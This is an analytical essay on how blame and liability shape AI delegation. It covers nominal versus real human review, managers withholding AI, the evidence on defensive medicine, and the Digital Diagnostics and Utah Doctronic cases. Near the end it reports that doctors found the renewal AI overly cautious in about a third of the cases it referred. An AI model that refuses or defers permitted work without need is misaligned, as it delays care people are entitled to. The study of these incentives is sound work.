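The blame shares must differ, though, for the organization to buy the signature. If all four arrangements had the same share, the organization would be spending 10,000 to avoid at most 5,000 of blame. It would instead choose AI alone if the common share were below 0.8 and real review if it were higher. A small but equal blame share therefore leads to too much autonomy. Hoshino proves a similar result in *The Price of Over-Delegation* for chains of AI agents that hand work to one another. When developers bear only part of the cost of each handoff,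 they build longer chains than would be best for everyone.

### Making real review visible

The result disappears if outsiders become somewhat better at recognizing nominal sign-off and its blame share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The private cost of nominal sign-off is then 0.4 × 295,000 + 10,000 = 128,000. Real review still costs 120,000, so the organization chooses it. The switch happens at a blame share of about 0.37, which is less than half the share for AI alone.

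Suppose an investigation might reveal that sign-off was only nominal, and that the organization would then bear a 0.8 share of the blame, the same as for AI alone, instead of 0.2. If the chance of exposure is π, the expected share is 0.2 + 0.6π. Real review becomes better for the organization than nominal sign-off once π is above about 29%, so outsiders don't need to detect every empty signature.

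Reducing blame for organizations with real review works less well. Even if their blame share fell to zero, real review would still cost 80,000 in wages, against 69,000 for nominal sign-off. With these numbers, reducing their blame can't be enough, and outsiders have to blame nominal sign-off more. Cheaper review would also help, but its staff cost would have to fall below 29,000.

If outsiders never learn to tell real review from nominal sign-off, raising the blame for both can still lead organizations to choose real review, but only if they bear most of the harm. Real review prevents 95 more errors than nominal sign-off, which avoids 95,000 in harm, and costs 70,000 more. An organization therefore does better with real review only if the share of harm it bears under either option is above 70,000 / 95,000, or about 0.74. Organizations that bore a third or even half of the harm would still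 choose nominal sign-off.

All of this assumes the organization knows its error rates. Suppose it bears the full harm but believes the AI system makes 200 errors when it makes 300. If it expects reviewers to catch a third of them, it will estimate the cost of AI alone at 200,000 and the cost of real review at about 213,000. It will then choose AI alone, which will actually cost 300,000.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model this kind of mistake in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. A user sees an algorithm's prediction, then decides how much effort to put into judging the case. Making her pay for all the harm gives the best result if she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. If she overestimates it, shifting some of the liability to the manufacturer can be better. The manufacturer then gains less from exploiting her misplaced trust, and under some conditions she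 also puts in more effort.

### A manager who does not pay the staff

In this model, an organization that pays its own staff has little reason to withhold AI. Even if nobody blamed it for human errors, using only people would cost 200,000, much more than either reviewed arrangement. But a manager usually makes the decision, and the wages may come out of someone else's budget.

Suppose she bears none of the staff cost. Her blame shares are the same as the organization's, except that her share for either form of reviewed AI is slightly higher, at 0.3, because she signed the proposal to use it. People alone then cost her 50,000, AI alone 240,000, nominal sign-off 88,500 and real review 60,000. She therefore withholds the AI system, which is by far the worst choice for society.

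Wages don't matter to her, so she chooses only on blame. Human work produces 500 errors and real review 200, so she withholds if each error under real review brings her more than two and a half times as much blame as a human error. If her blame share is 0.1 for human errors, she withholds once her share for errors under real review exceeds 0.25. At 0.2, real review would cost her only 40,000 and she would choose it. At equal blame shares, she would never prefer nominal sign-off to real review, since real review results in fewer errors and somebody else pays for it.

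Real reviewers probably do not often face a ratio as high as two and a half, since hospitals in the earlier experiments received almost no extra blame for working interactively with an AI system. However, a manager may fear her board more than the public.

Managers report making choices of this kind. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about "defensive decisions", in which managers choose an option that protects themselves over the one that is best for the organization. On average, respondents said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

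The researchers consider these figures conservative because invitations passed from superior to subordinate, and superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded them. The figures could also be too high, since "a defensive component" is a loose phrase and some respondents may have counted decisions they would have made anyway. The survey was not about AI, so it supports the motive the model gives the manager but not any of the model's numbers.

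Most managers probably bear some of the staff cost, through a budget or a target. The manager's choice changes twice as that fraction rises:

| Fraction of staff cost she bears | People alone | Nominal sign-off | Real review | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 88,500 | 60,000 | People alone |
| 20% | 90,000 | 90,500 | 76,000 | Real review |
| 50% | 150,000 | 93,500 | 100,000 | Nominal sign-off |

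Using AI alone costs the manager 240,000 whatever share of the wage bill she bears. She stops withholding the AI when her share reaches about 8%, and switches from real review to just signing off at about 41%. Some responsibility for the wage bill therefore stops her from withholding the AI, but too much leads her to sign off without real review. At 20%, she does what is best for society, but only because her incentives happen to balance.

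Existing employees can also make withholding attractive to the organization itself. If it can't dismiss its current staff, or treats their wages as already spent, it leaves the 200,000 out of its comparison. Using people alone then costs only the 50,000 in blame. Nominal sign-off still costs 69,000 if the signer is a new hire, so the organization withholds AI even with its original blame shares.

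### When the AI system improves

Real review is the best arrangement for society only while the AI system makes enough errors to be worth checking. Review costs 80,000 and catches a third of the system's errors. If that share holds, review prevents more than 80,000 units of harm only when the system makes more than 240 errors. Below that, AI alone has the lowest social cost.

The organization would keep nominal sign-off for much longer. If sign-off still catches the same small proportion of errors and the shares of blame don't change, the organization does better with it than with AI alone until the system makes fewer than about 17 errors in 10,000 decisions. When the system makes between 17 and 240 errors, letting it act alone would be best for society, but the organization would still pay someone to approve its decisions.

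De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find a related pattern in a model of an expert who can pay to check an AI recommendation before taking a risky action. When the AI system is inaccurate, the expert takes the safe option even if the system recommends the risky one. When accuracy is moderate, the expert checks the recommendation first, and when accuracy is high, the expert acts on it without checking. If checking is too unreliable to justify its cost, the expert never checks.

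The 80,000 for real review may also be too low when errors become rare, because an employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider an employer who pays reviewers according to the accuracy of their final answers. A reviewer who approves everything is right whenever the AI system is right. As the system's errors become rarer, a reviewer earns less by looking for them, so the employer must offer more to keep the reviewer looking. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the necessary payment grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the system's error rate. Lowering *p* from 3% to 0.3% would make this minimum ten times higher. Other payment formulas can slow the growth, but no formula based only on accuracy can stop it.

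Their solution is for the employer to deliberately make the AI system wrong on a small, random fraction of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reviewer's reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the system makes on its own, and the cost stays finite. This works only if reviewers can't recognize the planted cases.

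Without such a scheme, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive could push an organization toward either extreme. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, notes that leaders may delay using advanced AI, rely on it completely or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, even when people and AI together would do best. An organization could make any of these choices without fearing blame. If it withholds AI, it may just be unable to afford attentive review.

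### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single year and assumes a fixed number of errors. In practice, a reviewer's corrections could help the developer improve the system, while employees who only sign off might lose the skill to do more than that. An organization that withholds AI also learns little about how well the system would have performed.

Developers also respond to blame. In the model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026), a doctor who follows wrong AI advice about a disadvantaged patient may be liable if the AI system is less accurate for that patient's group. As liability rises, the doctor at first uses AI less for these patients. When liability is high enough, the developer invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and the doctor uses AI more again. A model with fixed error counts would show only the initial fall.

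The model also leaves out competition. A rival that saves money with nominal sign-off could undercut an organization that pays for real review. Herding matters too, because once most rivals use AI, the manager's share of the blame for using people alone might rise from 0.1. If it rose above 0.12, she would stop withholding AI and choose real review, even though her own AI system had not changed.

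The model also treats the organization, or its manager, as a single decision-maker whose instructions everyone carries out. Suppose the organization pays 80,000 for real review but its reviewers approve everything, so 295 errors remain. Its private cost is then 139,000 and the social cost is 375,000, worse than any other use of AI considered here.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system without checking the result, or give it to the system and verify the result. The institution cares more about the outcome than the worker does. In the paper's numerical illustration, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI system at 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and a failure is worth −6 and −12. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

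For a worker who can't spot the system's errors, handing over a task is worth 3.1, and doing it by hand is worth 4.5 minus her effort. If her effort is 1.3, she works by hand and the institution gets about 7.1. If it is 1.5, she hands over everything and the institution gets 4.9. Each task she hands over changes her payoff by the same amount, so she hands over either all of them or none. This worker has no bias and nothing to hide, so a reviewer who approves everything is not necessarily trying to avoid blame.

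Finally, the model assumes that real review always reduces errors, but reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they fixed 100 of the AI system's errors but introduced more than 20 of their own, AI alone would have the lower social cost. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, used simulations to compare people, machines and combinations of the two on tasks of varying complexity. In complex settings, the combination could be the most valuable option, but only if the two performed better together. Otherwise, it could be worse than either alone.

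## What defensive medicine shows about decisions made in fear of lawsuits

Lawsuits over AI mistakes are too recent to show much about how fear of being sued changes behavior. Doctors have feared malpractice suits for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. *Defensive medicine* is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from malpractice claims. The case review *Defensive Medicine* quotes the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, which counted decisions as defensive if doctors made them "primarily (but not solely)" because of concern about liability. The words "not solely" matter because a doctor who orders a scan may want both to rule out a tumor and to have the scan on file in case of a lawsuit.

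Researchers distinguish two forms of defensive medicine. *Assurance* means adding services of little or no medical value, such as extra tests and referrals. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, doctors may do this to prevent a bad outcome, discourage the patient from suing, or persuade a court that they met the standard of care. *Perceptions of Medical Malpractice Liability and Informed Consent Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* (2026) also counts excessively detailed notes written "for the file". *Avoidance* means refusing risky patients or giving up risky procedures.

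An extra approval on an AI system's output resembles assurance. It can prevent a bad outcome if the reviewer actually checks the output. Otherwise, it can only discourage a claim or help defend against one. Withholding the AI system resembles avoidance, except that a loan applicant whom the model doesn't assess still gets a decision from staff, whereas a patient whom a surgeon turns away has to find another surgeon or go without.

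### What doctors report

In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims. Of the 824 who completed the survey (a 65% response rate), 93% reported practicing defensive medicine, and 92% reported "assurance" behavior, such as ordering extra tests. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% reported ordering clinically unnecessary imaging. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue.

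These figures measure how many doctors ever practice defensively, not how much of their work is defensive. In a study described in HealthExec's *‘Defensive medicine’ represents small portion of medical costs*, 36 hospital doctors rated 4,215 of their own orders and judged 28% to be at least partly defensive.

Even that figure may be too high as a measure of what lawsuits cause. A doctor can't easily tell what he would have ordered if nobody could sue him, and may attribute to lawyers a test that he would have ordered anyway out of habit, ordinary caution or interest in the fee. The Pennsylvania doctors also answered during a period of turmoil in malpractice insurance, when many of them had reason to want the law changed. (Some doctors might understate the problem instead, since it is embarrassing to admit to useless tests.)

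A study reported by Insurance Journal (2013) compared doctors' stated worries about malpractice with the care their patients received under Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Patients of more worried doctors got more diagnostic tests and more referrals to emergency departments, whether or not their state had adopted common malpractice reforms. The doctors' perceived risk, rather than their actual risk, predicted their behavior. But doctors who worry about lawsuits may be more cautious in general, so the worry may not have caused the extra tests.

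How people protect themselves from blame seems to depend on the choices open to them. In a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), doctors who were more anxious reported more assurance but no more avoidance. Emergency doctors generally can't choose their patients. An employee whose employer requires her to use an AI system can't avoid it either, so she can protect herself only by adding checks and records.

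### Patients who could not sue

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) measured the effect of malpractice law by comparing trends in states that had reformed their laws with trends in states that had not. It used data on elderly Medicare patients hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that limited liability directly, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no important change in deaths or serious complications.

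*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) also reports that spending fell more for patients with ischemic heart disease (a restricted blood supply to the heart) than for heart attack patients. Doctors probably have more doubt about whether to treat the milder condition intensively. The paper estimates that the extra treatment due to liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The main weakness is that states choose whether to reform. If states with caps were also changing in some other way that held down spending, the comparison would overstate the effect of the caps.

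Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, had a better comparison. The US Military Health System insures service members and their families, and federal law gives them different rights to sue:

| Patient | Treated on a military base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependent or retired | Can sue | Can sue |

Military hospitals may spend less for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so comparing active-duty patients on and off base would not isolate the effect of being unable to sue. Dependents and retirees can sue in both places, which makes it possible to correct for those other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that care on base costs 7% less for dependents and 12% less for active-duty patients. The 7% reflects how military hospitals work, and the remaining 5 percentage points can be attributed to active-duty patients'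 inability to sue.

This still works only if thriftiness affects both groups of patients equally and sicker soldiers don't systematically choose one kind of hospital. So Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care regardless of their health. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and both approaches gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Their mortality and readmission rates were no worse, although the researchers did not consider these results conclusive.

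The true effect could be larger than 5%, because doctors on a base treat dependents as well as soldiers, and habits they form with patients who can sue may carry over to patients who can't. The effect could also be different outside the military, since service members are healthier than the general population and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. In a 2020 study of the same military system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed more cesarean sections when mothers could not sue. Doctors can be sued over an operation, so the threat of liability may have discouraged some of them from performing cesareans.

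### Reforms that changed little

Several large legal reforms had hardly any visible effect on emergency care. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the malpractice standard for emergency care to gross negligence, so patients had to prove much worse carelessness than in an ordinary malpractice case. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared advanced imaging, hospital admissions and charges per visit for Medicare patients in these states and in neighboring states from 1997 through 2011. The only reduction among the nine combinations of state and outcome was a 3.6% fall in charges per visit in Georgia.

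This is hard to reconcile with the military result, because the reforms came fairly close to immunity. Perhaps the doctors did not trust the new protection, or their habits were so old that the law no longer made much difference. They may also have had other reasons to order scans, such as payment or convenience.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews over 100 findings on malpractice reforms. It concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce many services without harming patients, but have no clear effect on diagnostic tests or childbirth. Across all reforms, ten findings showed a decrease in intensive childbirth procedures, ten showed an increase, and 30 showed no effect. Two studies found that caps raised Medicare spending on doctors' services. One suggested explanation is that doctors who feel safer tolerate more uncertainty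 about treatment, which can make care cheaper or more expensive.

Counting findings in this way gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and a null result may only mean that the data were too noisy. Still, we can't assume that every liability reform would achieve the 5% found in military hospitals. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office predicted that a national package of reforms would lower medical costs by only 0.3% through reductions in defensive care.

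The mixed evidence on tests is particularly puzzling because military immunity had its largest effect on testing. One possible reason is that a cap reduces what a losing defendant pays but still lets the patient sue. If doctors order tests mainly to avoid being sued, a smaller payout won't reassure them much.

### Why doctors with insurance still worry

Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, and their premiums do not depend strongly on their own claims record. Financially, then, they should care little about being sued.

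Lawsuits against doctors are common, though most don't lead to a payment. Jena, Seabury and colleagues (2011) examined the records of 40,916 doctors covered by one large insurer between 1991 and 2005. In a given year, 7.4% of the doctors faced a claim, but only 1.6% had a claim that led to a payment, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Beyond the Hearsay*. Among neurosurgeons, 19.1% faced a claim each year. Over a career, a doctor in a high-risk specialty is almost certain to face at least one.

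Even a claim that fails takes time and causes stress, and insurance covers neither. Kessler reports that a malpractice claim took around four years to resolve. He and McClellan estimated that reducing the burden of legal defense by a quarter would lower treatment intensity for elderly heart patients by about 6%, without harming them. That is comparable to the effect of capping damages.

A claim can also damage a doctor's reputation. ACEP Now's *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine* explains that when a claim over a military doctor's care leads to a payment and a review committee finds negligence, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank. An entry can make it harder to find a private-sector job later.

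Doctors seem to react to lawsuits more out of fear than out of financial calculation, according to evidence from one Chinese city. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) linked health insurance claims to malpractice lawsuits there. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away more high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. Doctors in departments not named in the suit reacted too. The changes were about the same whether the hospital won or lost, and they disappeared within ten weeks. A nonfatal assault on a colleague had a much stronger effect than a lawsuit, although it created no liability.

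Uncertainty about the law adds to the worry. According to research that Kessler cites, only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. These figures are decades old, but if they are still roughly right, careful work gives a doctor limited protection, and it makes sense to put effort into looking careful as well.

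Legal uncertainty encourages some precautions more than others. Frakes, in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (2015), points out that a doctor unsure what a court will expect could face liability for operating as well as for not operating. The two fears may roughly cancel, but with most diagnostic tests they don't, because the test itself seldom harms anyone. A doctor is therefore much more likely to regret omitting a test than ordering one. Requiring a signature on an AI system's output is similar, because hardly anyone sues over an extra signature.

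Doctors might also conclude from experience that defensive medicine protects them from lawsuits. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports that higher-spending doctors faced fewer claims in six of seven specialties. In internal medicine, the lowest-spending fifth of doctors spent about $19,000 per hospital admission and had a 1.5% chance of a malpractice allegation the following year. The highest-spending fifth spent about $39,000 and had a 0.3% chance, and they did not pay the extra $20,000 themselves. The comparison adjusts for the mix of patients, but it can't show whether the spending prevented mistakes, impressed patients or was only correlated with some other difference between the doctors.

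### The pull of custom

Understanding liability pressure requires knowing what the law demands. In most fields, a defendant can't escape a finding of negligence just by showing that everyone else did the same. Judge Learned Hand explained in a case about tugboats without working radios that a whole trade may be slow to adopt useful devices. According to Peters (2024), American doctors were under the same rule in 1900 but gained the power to set their own standard as their social status rose. For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed that customary medical practice defined the care a doctor owed.

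When the law judges doctors against customary practice, it mostly reinforces what they already do. Frakes uses this to explain why damage caps often achieve little. A cap weakens the penalty for departing from custom, but the payment systems and training that produced the custom remain. Changing the legal standard should have more effect than capping damages.

In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, Frakes and colleagues (2015) used a change in the law to test whether liability standards affect how doctors practice. Many states once judged doctors by local customs and later adopted a national standard. After the change, local surgery rates moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties. A general increase or decrease in fear would not easily explain this, because moving toward the national rate means surgery rates rise in some places and fall in others.

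Custom is less dominant than it was. Tacconelli and colleagues note that American and German law have both moved toward a standard based on what a competent doctor would reasonably do in the circumstances. But what other doctors do remains important evidence of what is reasonable.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a transitional period in which medical AI is not yet customary, but doctors are not yet negligent if they don't use it. Without clear custom to guide them, doctors could face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. Some British general practitioners already expect AI to raise the standard they are judged by. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* quotes one who said a patient might "sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

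### How far the analogy goes

Fear of lawsuits probably affects decisions about AI in the same direction as decisions in medicine. People who fear a lawsuit often add precautions that are easy to point to afterwards, or avoid the risky activity, even if someone else would pay the damages. The results are often no better. Custom should also influence decisions about AI, as it does in medicine, and it gives organizations a legal reason to copy one another. If most lenders have an employee approve each output in two minutes, two minutes may come to seem like reasonable care.

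The size of the effect is much less certain. Malpractice claims are routine in medicine, but claims involving AI seem to be new. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Fear of AI claims could be weaker than fear of malpractice claims because AI claims are rare, or stronger because nobody knows what to expect.

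Payment is probably the most important difference. Under fee-for-service, a doctor or hospital earns more by providing more care, and the patient's insurer pays most of the bill, so a defensive scan can bring in revenue. The lender has to pay an employee to check its model, and the checking brings in no revenue.

It is unclear whether fee-for-service payment makes fear of liability more or less powerful. Frakes argues that this fear has little effect under fee-for-service, since doctors already treat almost everyone who might benefit. He found that damage caps had more effect where more people belonged to health maintenance organizations, insurers that restrain spending. Kessler and McClellan found the opposite for patients with less severe heart disease. Liability reforms reduced spending on these patients less where such managed care was common, apparently because managed care had already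 removed some of the waste.

The difference in who pays suggests which precautions a deployer will choose. A defensive scan is wasteful, but it is a real check that occasionally finds something, and doctors can order it because others pay. In the earlier model, a manager who bore half of the staff cost preferred nominal sign-off to real review, and most deployers bear all of it. The closest medical counterpart to their precautions may therefore be the overlong note a doctor writes for the file.

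There is only limited evidence that organizations, which usually bear the liability for AI mistakes themselves, respond more calmly to the threat of lawsuits than doctors do when patients can sue them personally. In two studies where the hospital was the defendant, care still became more defensive. Kim and Li (2024) found that lawsuits against Chinese hospitals led to more MRI scans that showed nothing wrong, especially at hospitals that had lost. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that winning or losing made little difference.

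The military evidence supports the same conclusion. A dependent who sues over care on a base sues the federal government, not the doctor. Much of Frakes and Gruber's comparison is therefore between patients who could sue no one and patients who could sue the doctor's employer.

### What to look for in the use of AI

If AI disputes take as long as the malpractice claims that Kessler described, many claims over mistakes made in 2026 will remain open until about 2030. Until then, managers will have few outcomes to learn from. Their own worry about liability should be a better predictor of how they use AI than differences between state laws, as it was for the Medicare doctors. Researchers could test this by 2028 by surveying managers and comparing their answers with logs of what their AI systems are allowed to do without approval.

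A lawsuit or public scandal over an AI mistake will probably make an organization's reviewers more cautious, even in departments that had nothing to do with the mistake. They would overrule the system more often, refer more cases to their superiors and write longer notes. If the Chinese lawsuits are a good guide, most of this will fade within about ten weeks and the final error rate will hardly change. A lasting rise in corrected errors would mean that organizations learn more from lawsuits than doctors do.

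Worried employees will likely use AI less if they are allowed to refuse it. If their employer requires it, worry will likely be associated with more approvals and documentation instead, as it was among the emergency physicians in Türkiye.

Laws that only cap damages for AI mistakes should have little effect on how much time reviewers spend on each case. A new professional standard should have a larger effect, which would appear in hospitals' time records within two or three years. If a national body declared an AI check of brain scans to be normal practice, hospitals that rarely used one would start using it more often, and rural hospitals would probably change most. Matching the usual practice can also lower quality. If the usual review of an AI result took two minutes, hospitals that had been spending ten would have a reason to cut back.

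## When organizations hold AI systems back

Caution is sometimes justified, so a convincing case of under-delegation needs a system that performs at least as well as current practice and that the organization could afford and lawfully use, but won't allow to act alone. Showing that fear of blame is the cause also requires evidence that the organization reversed its decision when the blame changed and the system stayed the same.

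The lender's model seems to pass the first part, since it wrongly refuses fewer applicants than the staff do. Suppose the head of lending still won't let it refuse loans alone, so the developer offers to pay for every wrongful refusal. If she then agrees, fear of liability may have been the obstacle, or she may have taken the offer as a sign that the developer trusts its model, and so come to think the model more accurate. If she still says no, she may doubt the model, or she may be afraid for her career, which the developer's money wouldn't protect.

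### The reasons managers and doctors give

In *Decision-making risks slow down the use of artificial intelligence in business*, Tse and Karimov (2022) describe fear of blame among clients they had watched decide whether to buy AI systems. Assessment teams often agreed that a system was sound, but few members would personally vouch for the purchase, because colleagues would blame whoever had "bought" the technology if it failed. The company would get most of the gains while the decision-maker would bear the downside, so it was often safer to say no.

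This is very close to the head of lending's position, but Tse and Karimov gave no figures. Their clients also doubted whether the models would work on live data, whether the vendors would survive and whether the savings would justify the price. These doubts are hard to separate from fear of blame, because someone who was sure a system would work would have much less to fear from vouching for it.

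In medicine, Covington's *AI brings new insurance concerns for healthcare providers* (2023) describes an American Medical Association survey in which doctors' top concern was whether their malpractice insurance would cover AI tools. Most of the doctors were using such tools or planned to soon, so the concern evidently did not stop them, but it might still affect how much they let the tools do alone. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned that outsized liability concerns can make health organizations conservative about adopting AI, but it did not measure this effect.

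A ranking of concerns can't show how much each one affects a decision. Researchers could learn more by asking hospital managers to choose between hypothetical systems that differ in accuracy, privacy, price and who pays for errors. They could then estimate how much accuracy managers would give up for protection from liability. Fear of liability would be a serious obstacle if managers valued a developer's promise to pay as much as halving the error rate, but if they placed almost no value on that promise, the doctors' top concern would have little effect on managers' choices.

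### What insurers will cover

Insurance can limit autonomy even if nobody at the hospital fears blame. Covington's lawyers noted in 2023 that insurers had not yet revised malpractice policies for AI, and that insurers often exclude a new risk or cover only a small part of it. By October 2025, some insurers were adding special terms or separate AI cover, particularly for practices that rely very heavily on AI, according to Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025).

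Neither account gives the share of policies that exclude AI or that cover it only if a person approves the output. Under an approval condition, a hospital that let the system act alone would have to pay for any harm itself, while one that added a doctor's signature would be insured. Unless the insurer checked how the doctor reviewed each case, a signature without real review would also meet the condition. Limiting the system's autonomy would then be a sensible response to the hospital's insurance, whatever its managers felt about blame.

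### Eye screening without an eye doctor

If fear of liability holds AI back, organizations should give it more autonomy when somebody else agrees to pay for errors. The usual example is LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness. Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, says that in 2018 the system became the first AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a diagnosis at the point of care without a doctor's oversight. A primary care clinic can therefore get a result without waiting for a specialist to read the images. The system makes only this diagnosis and does not treat patients.

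People often cite Digital Diagnostics as a developer that accepts liability for its system's performance. Under such an arrangement, the developer would pay if the system missed a disease, while the clinic would presumably still answer for its own mistakes, such as losing the result. In 2023, the company announced a study of liability, regulation and costs for autonomous AI, co-authored by its founder, the physician Michael Abràmoff (Digital Diagnostics, 2023).

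Developer liability is one of several things that accompany autonomy here. In an interview with AdvaMed (2026), a medical technology trade association, Jacque Engle of Digital Diagnostics stressed clinical validation, FDA clearance, fitting the system into clinics' routines, and payment. The company had obtained a billing code specifically for autonomous AI. A clinic that can't charge for screening has a reason to refuse the system even if the developer promises to pay for every error.

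Digital Diagnostics profits when insurers pay for screening, so it has a reason to emphasize payment. Still, its explanation is at least as plausible as the one based on liability. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare similar clinics with the same clearance and billing code but different contracts on who pays for errors. Clinics that had all these advantages and still sent every image to a specialist would also be good candidates for under-delegation.

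### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system questions patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed agreement despite its title.

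The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system passes complicated cases to a doctor.

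Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases, but the company has since described the phases differently.

| Phase | In the agreement | In the company's later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves the first 250 renewals in each class of drug |
| 2 | A doctor checks every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors check 10% of cases |
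| 3 | Doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Doctors make spot checks |

The difference matters for judging whether the state is being slow. The agreement lists drugs in nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would total 2,250. The first phase might then be long only because some classes had few patients.

Responsibility for errors is also divided. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies, so they can sue Doctronic. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state agencies involved. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor relied on the AI system and had no direct contact with the patient. This arrangement reduced the doctor's professional risk and left the company with most of the financial risk.

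*Doctronic*, an account of an interview on the podcast *BUILDERS*, adds that the company needed malpractice insurance for its AI system before Utah would approve the trial. The agreement contains no insurance clause, so this requirement may have been informal. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, found a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market in London. The underwriters' approval may also have reassured Utah about safety. The developer's offer to the head of lending raises the same difficulty.

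It isn't certain what the policy would have to pay for. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The courts haven't decided, mostly because nobody has brought them a case on the question.

The first renewals took place on December 15, 2025. More than six months later, in July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Insurance may have helped to get the trial approved, but if liability had been the only obstacle, the system could have started acting alone around the time of the first renewals.

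State officials gave safety as the reason, writing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the system had to show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. Phases would be a sensible way to test a system whose error rate nobody knows, but they would also protect officials from blame for a harmful renewal. Fear of blame would be a better explanation if the state kept full review after the system had met its targets.

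### Does the renewal system pass the test?

Data from the first five months are encouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information. After a second doctor reviewed those cases, at least one doctor had agreed with 97% of the recommendations. Doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on instead of renewing.

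For every 100 requests, then, a doctor questioned about six or seven renewals, and a second doctor shared the concern in about two of those cases. Nearly nine patients had to wait for a doctor who thought the wait was unnecessary. The system therefore seems to err more often by holding back than by renewing too freely. That may be the right balance, since a dangerous renewal can do much more harm than a short delay.

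These figures don't establish that the system is as good as current practice. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, although the state has since started an independent one. Agreement between a doctor and an AI system is weak evidence about patients' health. Most importantly, the figures include no ordinary renewals for comparison. Doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and a second doctor might question more than 9% of those too.

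The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes part of the right comparison. It considers whether the AI system should need access to a patient's full health record by looking at what information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. Requiring the system to have more information than the doctors it replaces might be under-delegation, unless the AI makes worse use of the same information.

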